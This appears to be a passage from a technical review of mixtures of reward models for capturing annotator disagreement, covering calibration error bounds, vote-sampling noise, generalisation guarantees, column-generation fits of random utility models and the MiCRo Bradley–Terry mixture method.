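They also checked whether the reward models differ by having each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. They then measured the Kendall correlation between the models' rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit TL;DR. The models are clearly not copies, but low correlations can come from noisy training as well as from different points of view. Retraining one model with a different random seed would help separate these two causes.

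In hand-picked examples, the first five models' top-scoring responses differ mainly in tone, length and emphasis. For a prompt asking for the most difficult sport, the first and fifth models gave their highest scores to what appears to be the same answer, about ice skating, skiing and base jumping. The top-scoring responses came from a set of 100 existing responses, since the experiment did not train a policy for each reward.

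### How hard is the single-reward limit to beat?

A deterministic reward can predict only 0 or 1, which is a serious handicap when people disagree. Take any reward function and its exact opposite, and give each a weight of 1/2. This mixture predicts 1/2 for every pair and has learned nothing. On a pair with majority share $p$, its error minus the deterministic limit is

$$\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2 - (1-p)^2 = p - \tfrac34.$$

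The trivial mixture therefore beats the limit whenever the average majority share is below 75%. By the averages in the table, it would win by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and lose by only 0.01 on PersonalLLM. On Reddit TL;DR it would lose by 0.09. Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset, is thus the only one where beating the limit in itself requires the mixture to know much about which responses people prefer. (The averages for the test prompts may differ a little.)

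The experiment doesn't include the probabilities of a single Bradley–Terry model, which would be a more informative baseline for matching vote fractions because the model can predict a value such as 2/3 directly. Halpern and colleagues instead treat a single reward's output as binary. This is reasonable for comparing policies, because strong reinforcement learning turns even a small reward gap into a nearly certain choice. The first reward model in each mixture could have served as a similar baseline without further training, since step 1 already fits its $\sigma(r(i) - r(j))$ to the votes.

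Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a baseline would be useful but imperfect. Their Bradley–Terry model trained on all the individual votes in MultiPref gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.67 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.58 when most called the pair a tie. Skywork-Reward, a larger Bradley–Terry model, gave 0.84 and 0.76, and the latter is far too high for ties. The squared error against the vote fractions can't be calculated from these averages, so it's unclear whether a mixture would do better.

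Zhang and colleagues also propose a different remedy, a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. The spread represents disagreement about that response. This raised the AUROC for detecting contested pairs by 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### The noise in three or four votes

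Test votes are also only a sample of what the population thinks. If $n$ annotators judge each pair and $p^*$ is the population's fraction, Halpern and colleagues show that a mixture's measured error is on average its true error plus

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}\right].$$

Even a perfectly calibrated mixture therefore has a measured error of $C$. If the population splits evenly on every pair, $C$ is 0.083 with three annotators and 0.063 with four. If 80% agree on every pair, $C$ is 0.053 and 0.040, respectively. The measured error may flatten at around six reward models partly because it is approaching $C$.

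The floor $C$ is the same for every mixture, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The average of $p(1-p)/(n-1)$ over the observed votes is an unbiased estimate of $C$. A three-to-one vote counts as 1/16 in that average, a two-to-two vote as 1/12 and a unanimous vote as 0. Subtracting the average from the measured error gives an estimate of the true error.

Noise affects the deterministic limit differently, because the ideal deterministic reward matches the majority of the votes actually cast and so fits random sampling variation that no trained model could predict. With two or three independent votes per pair, its expected error is exactly $C$, and a perfectly calibrated mixture does no better on average. With four votes, the mixture's expected error is lower by $(p^*(1-p^*))^2$, which is at most 0.063.

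The trivial mixture's lead of 0.12 on MultiPref is larger than this maximum, so sampling alone can't explain it. If four annotators chose at random, the majority share would average 69%, but the reported share is only 63%. The handling of ties is a likely cause. Halpern and colleagues write that they excluded tied judgements, but they report an average of 4.0 annotators per pair. If annotators who called a tie still count in the denominator, a pair with two votes for one response and two ties looks like an even split. This would raise the deterministic limit and make it easier to beat.

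If we treat PersonalLLM's ten reward models as the whole population, there is no sampling noise, and we know in advance that a weight of 1/10 on each model gives an exact mixture. We can therefore use PersonalLLM to test the fitting procedure itself, but not how well the procedure represents people.

### How many comparisons does a mixture need?

A mixture may fit its training votes and still do badly on new prompts. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured error of every mixture of $k$ reward functions is within

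$$\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(eN/D)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its expected value, which is the true error plus $C$. Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and

$$D = 20(d+1)k\,\log\left(2(d+1)k\right).$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the reward class, the largest number of pairs on which its reward functions can produce every combination of preferences. For linear rewards, $d$ is at most the number of features.

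The proof works by counting the different sets of predictions a mixture can make. On $N$ pairs, each reward function can produce at most about $N^d$ patterns of preferences, and the choice of weights multiplies the total by about $N^k$. The result grows like $N^{(d+1)k}$, much more slowly than the $2^N$ patterns a mixture would need to fit every possible set of votes.

The guarantee is far too weak to explain the experiments. Llama-3-8B's last layer supplies 4,096 features, so four linear rewards give a $D$ of about 3.4 million. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would then take almost six billion pairs, and even with only ten features it would take more than six million. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the rewards in the experiment were linear. Its main text describes training only the new last layer, but its appendix describes training all the parameters, which would make $d$ larger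 still.

The theorem also assumes that the pairs are independent. PersonalLLM has about 25 pairs per prompt, so its 263,256 pairs contain less information than the same number of pairs from separate prompts. The errors on held-out prompts are better evidence of generalisation than the bound.

The bound doesn't depend on $n$, so a developer with a fixed number of votes could collect one vote on each of many pairs and still aim for the right mixture. But the developer would need repeated votes on at least some pairs to measure the result, because a single vote per pair gives no estimate of $C$.

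### Exact fits for one prompt

Economists who test random utility models solve a similar problem under easier conditions, because they work with a single list of options and don't need to score new ones. They measure how far people's choices are from the closest set of choice probabilities that a mixture of rankings can produce.

The standard exact method is column generation, which alternates between two problems, as the RUMRUNNER heuristic does. The master problem finds the best weights for the current rankings, and the pricing problem searches all $m!$ rankings for the one with the largest total residual. Writing $y_{ij}$ for 1 if that ranking puts $i$ above $j$ and 0 otherwise, adding it lowers the error exactly when

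$$\sum_{i<j} e_{ij}\,(y_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}) > 0.$$

If the sum isn't positive, adding another ranking would not reduce the error, so the current mixture is optimal. A positive sum limits how much further the error can fall, so the method can stop early with a known accuracy. The five-step table for the seven annotators shows column generation reaching an exact fit with five of the 24 rankings.

Column generation has the same structure as the neural procedure, but it solves the pricing problem exactly, which guarantees the result. This step is also the bottleneck, because the pricing problem is a weighted Kemeny problem.

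Smeulders and colleagues' 2021 algorithm solves the pricing problem with an integer program. Chang and colleagues replace the integer program with a shortest-path search through the network of sets described earlier, in which each path from the empty set to the full set is a ranking. The weight of the step that adds an option depends only on which options are already in the set, so the search can work through the sets in order of size. For 25 options, the network has about 34 million sets and 419 million steps, but the computation consists of simple sums that a graphics processor can do in parallel.

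The new method was tested on a dataset with 25 options from a study of choice overload, the idea that people choose differently when they face too many options. The statistical test uses a bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data to see how large a distance chance alone could produce. The best existing method took 57 hours to run the test, and the new one took about 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. For a second version of the test, the running time fell from 8 hours to 12 minutes.

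Chang and colleagues also analysed choices made by two AI systems, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Their method took about two minutes, while existing methods had not converged after 24 hours. Neither system's choices fit any mixture of rankings, though DeepSeek V4 Flash came significantly closer. Developers who use language models as annotators may therefore collect tables that no calibrated mixture can reproduce, even without sampling noise.

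A developer with many responses to one prompt could also use an exact fit to find how much of a neural mixture's error on that prompt is unavoidable.

### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

Another group of methods fits mixtures by maximum likelihood, using single votes instead of vote fractions. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, model the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ on prompt $x$ as

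$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\left(r_k(i) - r_k(j)\right).$$

Each component is a Bradley–Terry model, and a small network called a router sets the weights for each prompt. An extra term in the loss favours equal weights, to keep one component from dominating the mixture. The components are linear rewards on top of a frozen three-billion-parameter reward model, so training them takes little compute.

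A single component can represent disagreement here, whereas a calibrated mixture can represent it only through differences between its members. If two thirds of annotators prefer $i$, one component with a reward gap of 0.69 fits the votes as well as two opposing, nearly certain components with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The components, like the members of a calibrated mixture, therefore need not correspond to groups of people.

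Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when the population consists of groups with different rewards. This matters for personalisation, which aims to predict what a particular group prefers. It doesn't give mixtures an advantage in predicting anonymous votes when each prompt has two responses, because a single model with unrestricted rewards can match the fraction of votes each response receives.

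MiCRo's second stage therefore adds context, such as an instruction describing what the user cares about. For each labelled example, the Hedge algorithm multiplies each component's weight by a power of the probability that component assigned to the observed choice, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The router learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the context, using 50 examples for each attribute.

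The attributes replace annotators in the experiments. HelpSteer2 includes separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Shen and colleagues turned each rating into a preference. They dropped training pairs on which all the attributes agreed. A second dataset, RPR, comes with criteria such as humour or scientific rigour. The table gives average accuracy across attributes:

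| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo with its router | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo components, reweighted using labelled test examples | 78.8% | 89.7% |

The last row uses HyRe, an earlier method for adapting a set of reward models to a user, with 16 labelled examples per attribute. On RPR, a few examples of the user's preferences helped considerably more than a description of them. The gain from the mixture also depends on the training data. After training on preference-700K, a general collection of preferences, MiCRo scored 81.1% on RPR, compared with 80.0% for a single reward.

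These accuracies are weak evidence of calibration. If 60% of people prefer a response, a model that gives it a probability of 0.99 is as accurate as one that gives it 0.60. Halpern and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure for their mixtures because they aim to reproduce the vote fractions rather than predict the majority's choice.

MiCRo also isn't guaranteed to find the best mixture. Its likelihood isn't convex, even with linear components, so training can stop at a local optimum. The standard Hedge algorithm guarantees a total loss never much higher than that of the best single component. But MiCRo trains a network to imitate Hedge's weights, and the guarantee doesn't cover the weights that network produces in new contexts.
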